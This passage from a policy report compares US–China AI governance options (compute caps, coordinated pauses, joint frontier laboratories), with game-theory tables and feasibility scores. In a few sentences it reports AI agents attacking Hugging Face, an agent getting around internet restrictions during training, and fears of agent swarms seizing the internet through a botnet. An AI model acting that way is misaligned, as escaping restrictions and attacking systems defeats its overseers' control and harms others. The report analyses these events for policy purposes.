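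The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Scher and colleagues think the total by late 2025 was probably between 100,000 and 1 million. The Institute for Progress's forecast of 7 percent for the end of 2027, reported by The Straits Times, is far below Epoch's figure of one third, partly because the institute's total also includes rented chips.

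Epoch's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000 that could each finish a banned training run in under three hours. If Beijing cooperated fully, a registration system could find far more of these chips than outside analysts can, but American inspectors would have to trust that the cooperation was real.

Negotiators would also have to decide which country's limit a rented chip counts towards. If it were the country where the chip is located, Chinese companies could avoid China's limit by renting chips in Malaysia. If it were the customer's country, cloud companies would have to identify their customers reliably. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends such identity checks even without a treaty, because estimates of China's computing power vary so widely.

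Registration would also expose smuggled chips, and the serial numbers in MIRI's register could help American investigators find out who sold them. An amnesty would make China more willing to declare these chips, but the United States would have to forgive smuggling that it is now trying to punish.

### Why each government prefers something else

Beijing would probably see a freeze as containment, since it would lock in China's disadvantage. Parts of MIRI's draft could have a similar effect, even though its training limit is the same for both countries. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's consent, which would give Washington a veto. The research rules would also restrict work on better chips, which could make Huawei's lag behind Nvidia permanent. Epoch AI expects that lag to be roughly three to four years through 2030.

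The draft also offers China an end to most current US chip controls, since sales of finished AI chips between members would normally go ahead under monitoring. Beijing might consider that a fair exchange, but it would have to believe that Congress would allow the sales, and Congress is currently trying to pass a law banning sales of the best chips to China.

Washington gets more of what it wants from controls it imposes alone than from a joint cap. Its own controls slow China without limiting American companies or requiring Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Supporters also think these controls work. Janet Egan, an author of a CNAS report on chip exports, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China’s AI progress". The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much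 advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Under a joint cap, Washington would give up growth at home in return for limits on China that it already partly has.

Military worries lead to the same preference. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets out the case made by supporters of restricting cloud rental. They say it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip while letting the same customer use it remotely, since China could use the computing power for warfare or intelligence either way. The November 2026 chip rules follow this reasoning.

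The smuggling estimates suggest, however, that one-sided controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling. A joint cap might be harder to evade, because China would have agreed to help enforce it and American suppliers would no longer be the only ones inspected. Much would depend on whether Beijing thought the terms were fair enough to be worth enforcing.

### The fit score

The score below is for a cap strict enough to restrain at least one of the two countries.

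| Test | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's stated position | 0 | Asks countries to build computing power faster and objects to limits on its access to chips |
| The US administration's stated position | 0 | Rejects capping American development |
| Adoption in the United States | 0 | Needs a new statute to bind private companies, and possibly a Senate treaty vote |
| Lead and lag | 0 | A freeze or proportional cap preserves China's disadvantage, and an equal cap costs the United States its lead or its growth |
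| **Total** | **0 out of 8** | |

MIRI's draft could reasonably get one point on the first test. It caps training runs without setting a national limit on chips, and Beijing has not said what it thinks of that idea. An appendix sketches a gradual route that would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI by the two leaders. Their governments would then open secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs before negotiating the cap. The first steps would score much better than the cap, and the incident channel already resembles one of them.

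Supporters of a cap can answer the charge of containment by pointing out that a cap, unlike export controls, would also limit the United States. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If both countries grew at that rate for another year, the United States would go from 72 units to about 238 and China from 10 to 33. Under a freeze, the United States would forgo about 166 units of growth and China 23. China would probably forgo even less, because export controls make it hard for China to match the global growth rate.

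This is a good reply, and Beijing would have reason to consider it if it came to doubt that China could catch up. But by the same figures, Washington would give up about seven times as much growth as Beijing, which it is unlikely to do unless it comes to fear American AI systems more than Chinese ones.

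## A coordinated pause

A coordinated pause is simpler to propose than a compute cap because the two countries would not first have to agree on how many chips each may own. In 2023, the best-known calls for a pause came from campaigners who asked AI companies to stop immediately. The people who took up the idea in 2026 mostly work for those companies, and they mostly want the ability to slow down later.

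### From stopping to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to Roussel and colleagues. No leading laboratory announced a pause. FLI asked for "all key actors" to take part but did not explain how to bring in China.

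FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, was narrower but had no time limit. It would let companies keep improving ordinary products but ban superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

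The next major appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026 and had more than 1,200 signatures from AI company employees within a day. They wanted Washington to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their main worry was automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter that the signatories came from all the major Western laboratories. The letter is therefore no evidence of what Chinese developers would accept.

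In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
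- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

| Text | Who would stop | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The date, ideally with shared safety rules in place |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
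| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet, but automated AI development could slow later | Not stated | Not stated |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Companies in democracies first, then China if possible | Nothing completely, but models would improve more slowly | Perhaps "an extra year or two" | Not stated |

The 2026 texts are easier to support than the earlier ones, partly because they leave the hardest questions open. The employees did not say how pacing would work, and Amodei did not say how much of a slowdown would be enough. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has since tried to fill in some of the detail. It recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would make a later slowdown possible without committing anyone to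 it.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

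His plan for China has four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level in between is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the US–Soviet missile agreements. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

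Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also supports measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's answers. Although he is the most prominent advocate of slowing down and people often associate him with a pause, by November he had rejected one outright. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He now wants Congress to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

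Critics distrust Amodei for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants more caution than Amodei does, and complains that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages other companies to race too. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but his company's interests are a good reason to let someone else set the pace, and they make it easier for Beijing to dismiss his argument.

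### What the companies did alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to the part of its training that prepares new models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies had largely resumed the halted work by September, according to the Center for American Progress. Then another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI told the press in late September that it would pause most work in which its strongest models use tools.

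These halts show that a company can stop within days, without a law or waiting for its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave something up by stopping while both were competing fiercely. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

But both companies stopped to repair their own safeguards, and each decided when its repairs were good enough. A few weeks' delay was unlikely to change which company led the industry. A government that paused for six months would take a much bigger risk, because it would worry about its rival's armed forces as well as its market share, and it could not sue the rival for breaking the deal. On 8 September, after the summer's halts, Bessent said that the United States "can't pause", so the halts evidently hadn't persuaded him.

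Even Anthropic and OpenAI did not set up a formal joint pause. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had suggested in June that the leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models, under strict conditions, to give safety research time to catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist has also supported coordinating future slowdowns. American competition law is one obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wants the government to grant them a waiver.

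### The choice as a game

Each government can pause or race, and its best choice depends on what the other does and on its own fear of losing control. The following example uses the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose the two countries are evenly matched. Building superintelligence first and safely is worth 100 points, and coming second is worth nothing. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, which harms both countries equally. If both pause, one still builds superintelligence later, but safely, so each has a 50 percent chance of the 100 points.

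The table gives one country's average score, first if losing control costs 100 points and then if it costs 400.

| | Cost 100, rival pauses | Cost 100, rival races | Cost 400, rival pauses | Cost 400, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 50 | 6 | 50 | −31 |
| **Country races** | 57 | 28 | 20 | −18 |

With a loss of 100 points, a country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does (57 points rather than 50 if the rival pauses, and 28 rather than 6 if it races). In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 28 points each, although each would get 50 if both paused.

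If the harm from losing control is set at 400 points, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses (50 points against 20) and to race if its rival races (−18 against −31). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the same game. The model becomes a stag hunt when the harm reaches about 160 points, the lower of its two thresholds for evenly matched countries.

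Even in a stag hunt, each country needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. If losing control means a loss of 400 points, a country should pause when it sees at least a 31 percent chance that its rival will too. If the loss is 200 points, that chance must be at least 79 percent. Governments therefore need better inspections when they are less afraid of losing control.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how expectations about a rival can prevent a pause even when the danger is obvious. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that just as bad as losing control. Washington would then build it, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of a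 Chinese project to below 10 percent.

Models of the race differ. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both games in one model, in which the outcome depends partly on what each country believes about the costs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, could create conditions for cooperation. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of doom, which is sensible because nobody can measure these numbers.

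### Why a bigger lead cuts both ways

The US and China are not evenly matched. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both raced. By the same formulas, the leader should pause, even if the other keeps racing, once losing control is about as bad as winning is good. The follower should keep racing until losing control is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between these two values, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

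A New Indian Express article argues that Amodei's essay describes this situation. Amodei assumes that China will not stop, and he wants export controls to keep it from overtaking American companies while they slow down. The article counters that Subversion ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that taking away its chips does not make it more afraid.

The formulas partly support this objection, because a wider gap makes China harder to persuade. But it also makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone. In the nine-in-ten example, a leader that paused while its rival raced would still win about two-thirds of the time. Amodei's plan is therefore a poor way to get a joint slowdown, though it is a reasonable way to make an American one less risky.

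### What cheating would cost

If both countries agree to a six-month pause and China secretly continues, the American lead shrinks by a month for every month that China works at full speed. The loss is smaller if secrecy slows the hidden project, or if inspectors discover it early and the United States resumes.

| US lead before the pause | China continues at full speed | China continues at half speed | US finds out after two months and resumes |
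|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead |

A country with a 12-month lead would therefore stay ahead even if the other side cheated completely, but one with a 4-month lead would fall behind. If the United States cheated instead, its 4-month lead would grow to 10 months. China has no lead to protect it, so it has at least as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections.

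Amodei has a longer slowdown in mind. If American companies worked at half speed for two years while China carried on as before, a 12-month lead would disappear. The last column of the table suggests that catching violations early matters more than catching all of them, since a country caught cheating within two months gains little.

This arithmetic may exaggerate China's gains. In September the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. If they depend heavily on distillation, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have no new American models to copy. But once AI systems do much of the research, a month of secret work could produce far more progress than a month does today.

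### How large the US lead is

After the September summit, Trump said the United States was a year or more ahead. Most published estimates are lower:

- Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from 4 months to 14.
- Scher and colleagues' figure from 2025 was about six months.
- An Associated Press report in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) said that Chinese models were just as capable by some measures.

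Trump's figure is near the top of the range that Epoch found. He may also be counting models that outsiders cannot test, since American companies keep some of their strongest ones private. The American lead in chips is much larger and would outlast a pause in training. Anthropic, which wants to keep the export controls, calls the democracies' lead in computing power "substantial" and urges them not to squander it.

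The administration claims a large lead over China but argues against a pause as if the lead were small. If the lead is as large as Trump says, he has less reason to fear a six-month pause than he suggests. If it is closer to Epoch's average, a pause that China secretly broke would erase nearly all of it, and Bessent's refusal makes more sense.

### How the two governments answered

Both governments reacted to Amodei's first essay within two days, and neither welcomed it. On 14 September Trump called the efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, The Korea Times reported. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions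 for containing China.

Guo rejected the essay, but it is less clear that he was rejecting a slowdown. He had been asked about a text that called for both slower development and continued chip controls, and his words fit an objection to the controls better. That month he also called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. An American proposal for a joint pause without new chip controls would better test Beijing's position, but Washington has never made one.

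Shortly before, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had set two conditions of its own. It demanded proof that any rules would bind American companies, and it asked why the United States did not first investigate those companies and submit them to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington could largely meet the second condition. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would do similar work sooner.

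Trump and Xi then met in Washington without announcing any slowdown. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but considered AI too important to their competition to take "aggressive action together". In Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of joint guardrails but still opposed anything that would "stifle" the technology. Some Democrats in Congress, however, want an American pause.

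### The fit score

The score below is for a verified pause of at least six months in training new frontier models, binding on companies in both countries.

| Test | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's stated position | 1 | Objects to slowdown calls that come with containment, but has not ruled out a joint pause on equal terms |
| The US administration's stated position | 0 | Bessent says "we can't pause", and Trump attacks efforts to slow development |
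| Adoption in the United States | 0 | Needs a new statute to bind private companies |
| Lead and lag | 0 | Freezes China's disadvantage if both sides comply |
| **Total** | **1 out of 8** | |

The first mark is generous, because Beijing has never asked for a pause and a stricter judge could read Guo's reply as a refusal. The last mark may be harsh, because if the agreement stopped only training, China could use the time to build more chips and data centres. But that would give Washington another reason to reject the agreement.

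A voluntary pause might earn a point on the third test, since companies have already halted some work without a law requiring it. Companies would still need a way to coordinate the pause without breaking competition law, and American companies would want proof that Chinese ones had stopped too.

The request in *Pacing the Frontier* would score much higher, with a total of 6 points. If the two governments only prepared the tools for a slowdown, they would not need a vote in Congress and neither would fall behind, which earns 4 points. Both governments' positions on the idea are unclear, which adds one point each.

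## A shared frontier laboratory

Unlike a pause, a shared laboratory would let the United States and China go on building frontier AI, but they would build it together. Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that about two dozen countries run jointly. They use the name for at least three very different institutions:

- a safety research centre that would study how to test and control AI without building frontier models
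- a consortium in which the United States and its allies would build frontier models together
- a single developer that includes China and has a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI

Only the single developer would replace the race between the United States and China. A safety centre would leave the race mostly unchanged, and an allied consortium could easily make it worse.

### Four plans for a joint developer

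*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the limit MIRI later chose. Member states would ban larger training runs elsewhere and make cloud companies block them. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global compute cap, so that the consortium's researchers could work without competitors.

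MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones. They would attempt stronger models only if that worked. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, so the laboratory might build nothing new for years. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project and put it in a neutral country such as Singapore. Their proposal has no voting rules, and they set aside the question of political feasibility.

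The campaigner Rufo Guerreschi wants a "Baruch Plan for AI", named after a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. His *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* proposes a new world organisation with a safety agency, an IT security agency and a Global Public Benefit AI Lab. Any state or AI company could join the laboratory, and the member states would run it democratically, according to the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*. After wide consultation, the organisation might eventually decide to release a superintelligence.

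The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* proposes including both superpowers but starting to build the laboratory before they join. The United States and China together hold more than 80 percent of the world's AI compute, so a laboratory without them would struggle to reach the frontier. In January 2025, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* argued that the world couldn't rely on the two countries to write the treaty. By late 2026, Guerreschi's coalition had changed its approach and was trying to persuade about a dozen people around Trump to back a treaty that the two countries would lead. It was spending about $7,500 a month.

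A third plan takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the plan as a work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong. The United States and eight allies would found the project, contract companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside it. The plan includes paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the members get far enough ahead to be able to slow down at dangerous moments.

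Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a purely bilateral laboratory. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it.

| | MAGIC | Global Public Benefit AI Lab | Intelsat for AGI | Joint US–China lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Any country, perhaps with the US and China as champions | Any state or AI company | The US and eight allies; China may join later | The US and China |
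| **Voting** | Not specified | Democratic, with temporary privileges for early members | By investment, with 52 percent for the US | Not specified |
| **Model weights** | Stay in a highly secure facility | Dangerous weights stay secret, and selected experts review them | Each founder holds an encrypted part | Each country gets its own version |
| **Private laboratories** | May not train frontier models | Become paid partners and keep their own products | Build models under contract, and need approval for other runs above 10²⁷ operations | One from each country joins the merger |

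China would have little say under Forethought's plan. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, the other founders 15 percent, and later members could buy no more than 23 percent between them. The last 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join. Votes depend on equity, and major decisions such as releasing a model need two thirds. The founders would together have 67 percent, so they could outvote China even if it bought the full 23 percent. Forethought excludes China from the founding group because it assumes Washington would refuse to include it.

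Goldstein and Salib treat the two countries as equals, which makes their proposal more attractive to Beijing but would require Washington to give up much more. They want the two sides to split roughly equally the computing power used to run finished models, known as inference compute. If the two countries pooled all their AI compute and took half each, the United States would give up more than two fifths of what it has, by Epoch AI's estimates.

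### What the precedents show

CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades. European states founded it in 1954, and its scientists do basic research and publish their results. It has no serious rival largely because nobody else wants to pay for a second collider. Companies and armies are competing to build frontier AI, so a joint laboratory would need laws to stop them. Politics has still affected CERN, which ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

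ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is more encouraging, because its members include both the United States and China, along with Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The members supply most of the parts themselves and share the research. But fusion power is still far from being a product, and ITER gives no member a clear military advantage over the others. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative itself points out that its laboratory, unlike ITER, would work on technology with huge and fairly predictable economic benefits. ITER is also many years behind schedule, and an AI laboratory with a similar delay would lose its place at the frontier unless it had a monopoly.

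The International Space Station shows that rivals can share a laboratory even when relations are terrible. Americans and Russians have kept it running through the war in Ukraine, partly because each side depends on the other's equipment. China was never a partner, and Congress later restricted NASA's cooperation with Beijing through the Wolf Amendment. China built its own station instead. If an allied AI consortium shut China out, China would probably build its own frontier AI too, and it already has laboratories doing so.

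Intelsat is the best precedent for a commercially valuable technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States and its allies signed the first agreement in 1964, only two years after Congress passed a law to set up the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. For important decisions, it also needed at least 8.5 to 12.5 percent of the votes from other members. Intelsat's satellites reached every continent by 1969.

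Intelsat shows that a technological leader will share ownership when it keeps control and gets something in return. But Washington wanted to beat Moscow in the space race and gain influence in developing countries, and the Soviet Union set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore good evidence for an allied consortium but almost none for a laboratory that includes the main rival. Armed forces also ran separate satellites. That separation would be harder with AI, because the same model can write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack.

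An administration that wants to keep its lead would notice that the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent.

### Who would hold the weights

Whichever country hosts a joint laboratory could send soldiers to seize the model. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a neutral site to reduce this danger. Forethought worries most about the United States, and would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. It would also split the model's encrypted weights between the founding countries, if technically feasible, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of those countries.

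Splitting the weights works less well with only two members. If each government held half, either could stop the laboratory during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The computers running the model would also have to use its weights, so whoever controls the building could try to copy them. Special hardware can hide data from a machine's operator, but neither government would be likely to trust it against a superpower with physical access.

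Goldstein and Salib avoid a dispute over who holds the model by giving each country its own version. They argue that software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it is an unusually cheap way to prevent either side from dominating. The laboratory would have to remain the best in the world, so that neither country would gain from building a secret rival. But a second version adds another chance of losing control, and each government could secretly train its version further. Its hidden project would start with everything the shared laboratory had learned.

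### Who may enter the building

In June 2026 the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including researchers, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

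Anthropic said in a statement that the order also covered its own foreign employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order took effect on 12 June, and Washington lifted it on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

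The order would have cut off a British scientist as well as a Chinese one, so an allied consortium would be at risk too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users of frontier AI. The order lasted less than three weeks, and a president who had just founded a joint laboratory probably wouldn't impose a similar one on it, but a later president might. Deemed-export rules also already restrict what American companies can show to Chinese staff.

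Beijing also restricts its AI researchers. Citing Bloomberg, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that people doing "advanced AI work" at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before they travel abroad. The evidence for this is weaker than for the American order, because Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, and the other accounts mostly repeat Bloomberg's report.

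Earlier reports describe similar restrictions. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports soon after the company released its R1 model in early 2025. Chinese officials also warned AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, partly because they feared Washington might detain them as leverage. Published rules are firmer evidence than these reports. Since 1 July 2026, China has restricted companies from sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

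China could approve the staff for a laboratory it had joined, but it would choose who went, so the Americans would have to work beside people whom Beijing had selected. MAGIC's staff would face strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and the two governments would have to agree on who did the checking. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest letting many countries join the ban on rival projects but few take part in the most advanced research, so a country could give up its own frontier models and still be excluded from that research.

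### What the companies would be paid

Hausenloy and colleagues would make frontier training illegal outside MAGIC, but they don't say what compensation, if any, companies would get for the lost business. American companies would probably sue. The US government has to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, though a court might treat a ban on large training runs as ordinary regulation rather than a taking.

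Forethought would keep the companies in business as contractors and let the largest ones buy non-voting shares. Guerreschi's laboratory would pay the companies a share of revenue and give them permanent access to its models. Private investors could also get non-voting shares.

These payments would come on top of a very large bill for computing power. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative asks for at least $15 billion initially and expects that figure to grow five- to tenfold each year, reaching between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion by the third year. Forethought likewise expects a single leading training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend continues. By comparison, the initiative puts ITER's total cost at about $20 billion, and CERN's annual budget is $1.2 billion. MAGIC might need much less computing power because it would have no rivals and would move slowly.

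### Who could leave with the knowledge

The Manhattan Project is a better guide to this problem than CERN. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that a huge project can keep its secrets, since the US military employed about 130,000 people on it while hiding its nature. But Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos as part of the British team, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and British scientists who had worked on the project helped Britain test its own bomb in 1952.

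A joint AI laboratory could end the same way. MAGIC's staff would sign secrecy agreements enforced by prison terms, and could not join similar projects afterwards. But Chinese and American courts would have to punish scientists who went home and helped their own governments, which seems unlikely after a breakdown in relations. The United States could also keep any data centres on its territory.

China would probably gain more from the shared know-how, because its models have trailed the American ones, but it would still have far fewer chips for applying that know-how. Goldstein and Salib see leaks between the two sides as an advantage, since they want both countries to advance together. An administration that wants to stay ahead would see the same leaks as a reason never to join. A commenter on the online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought the difficulty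 of stopping the technology from spreading might alone rule out even an allied project.

### China's alternative

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is not a joint developer. Its members don't pool chips, hold shares in a common model or agree to stop training their own.

WAICO could help poorer countries that want training and access, and it lets Beijing lead without giving anything up. China's support for it is therefore no sign that Beijing would merge DeepSeek with an American company. If anything, Beijing has less reason to do so now that it has its own institution to protect.

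### A centre for safety research only

A safety centre would avoid most of the custody and payment problems, because it wouldn't own a frontier model or replace any company. The two governments could also do some of the same work through their new dialogue, without a physical centre. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with OpenAI's Astra model, would add technical exchanges and "joint research where appropriate" to that dialogue. Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, is sceptical that it can happen. He wants the White House science office to coordinate much of the technical work, but the Wolf Amendment restricts that office's spending on cooperation with China.

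Elon Musk has suggested a simpler arrangement in which leading American and Chinese companies evaluate each other's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Chinese testers would need access to unreleased American models, but in June Washington cut foreigners off even from two models that customers were already using.

A safety centre could instead study models that anyone can download. Chinese developers publish many of theirs, and Chinese models are usually only months behind the best American ones. Researchers could learn a lot from downloadable models without handling anyone's secrets, but they might miss dangers that appear only in the strongest models. A shared computing cluster would also bring the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, such as a partner using it to build stronger AI.

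### The fit score

The table scores a single developer that includes China and replaces national projects, and a safety centre without frontier models.

| Test | Single developer | Safety centre |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's stated position | 1: wants shared access to AI, but claims every country's right to develop it and has not proposed a joint developer | 2: asks for cooperation on safety and the sharing of information about threats |
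| The US administration's stated position | 0: wants to win the race | 1: accepts sharing test methods, but has not said whether it would share a centre |
| Adoption in the United States | 0: needs a new statute to close private projects, and probably a treaty | 1: depends on which agency runs it and whether Congress has to fund it |
| Lead and lag | 0: costs the United States its lead | 1: depends on whether the research also makes AI more capable |
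| **Total** | **1 out of 8** | **5 out of 8** |

Forethought's consortium would appeal more to Washington than the single developer does, because the United States would control it. But it would offer Beijing a minority share in an American project and cut off AI-related trade with China if China refused to stop its own frontier training.

Goldstein and Salib would object to the zero given for the loss of the United States' lead. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a country that falls too far behind has a reason to attack, so they see the lead as a danger. They also think a joint laboratory requires less sacrifice than a cap or a pause. Two countries that scrap missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but if they stop building frontier AI, they also give up medicines and economic growth. In a joint laboratory, both would keep those benefits.

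This is a good argument against scoring the laboratory below a pause, and the two get the same total. But the argument depends on a government preferring a guaranteed draw to a chance of winning. In September, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

Forethought answers that the politics could change suddenly if American leaders came to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It considers this less likely than leaders treating AI as another very important technology, like electricity, but still thinks someone should work out the details in advance. Engineers could already test, without a treaty, whether a model's weights can be split safely between governments.

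## Why the ambitious proposals keep returning

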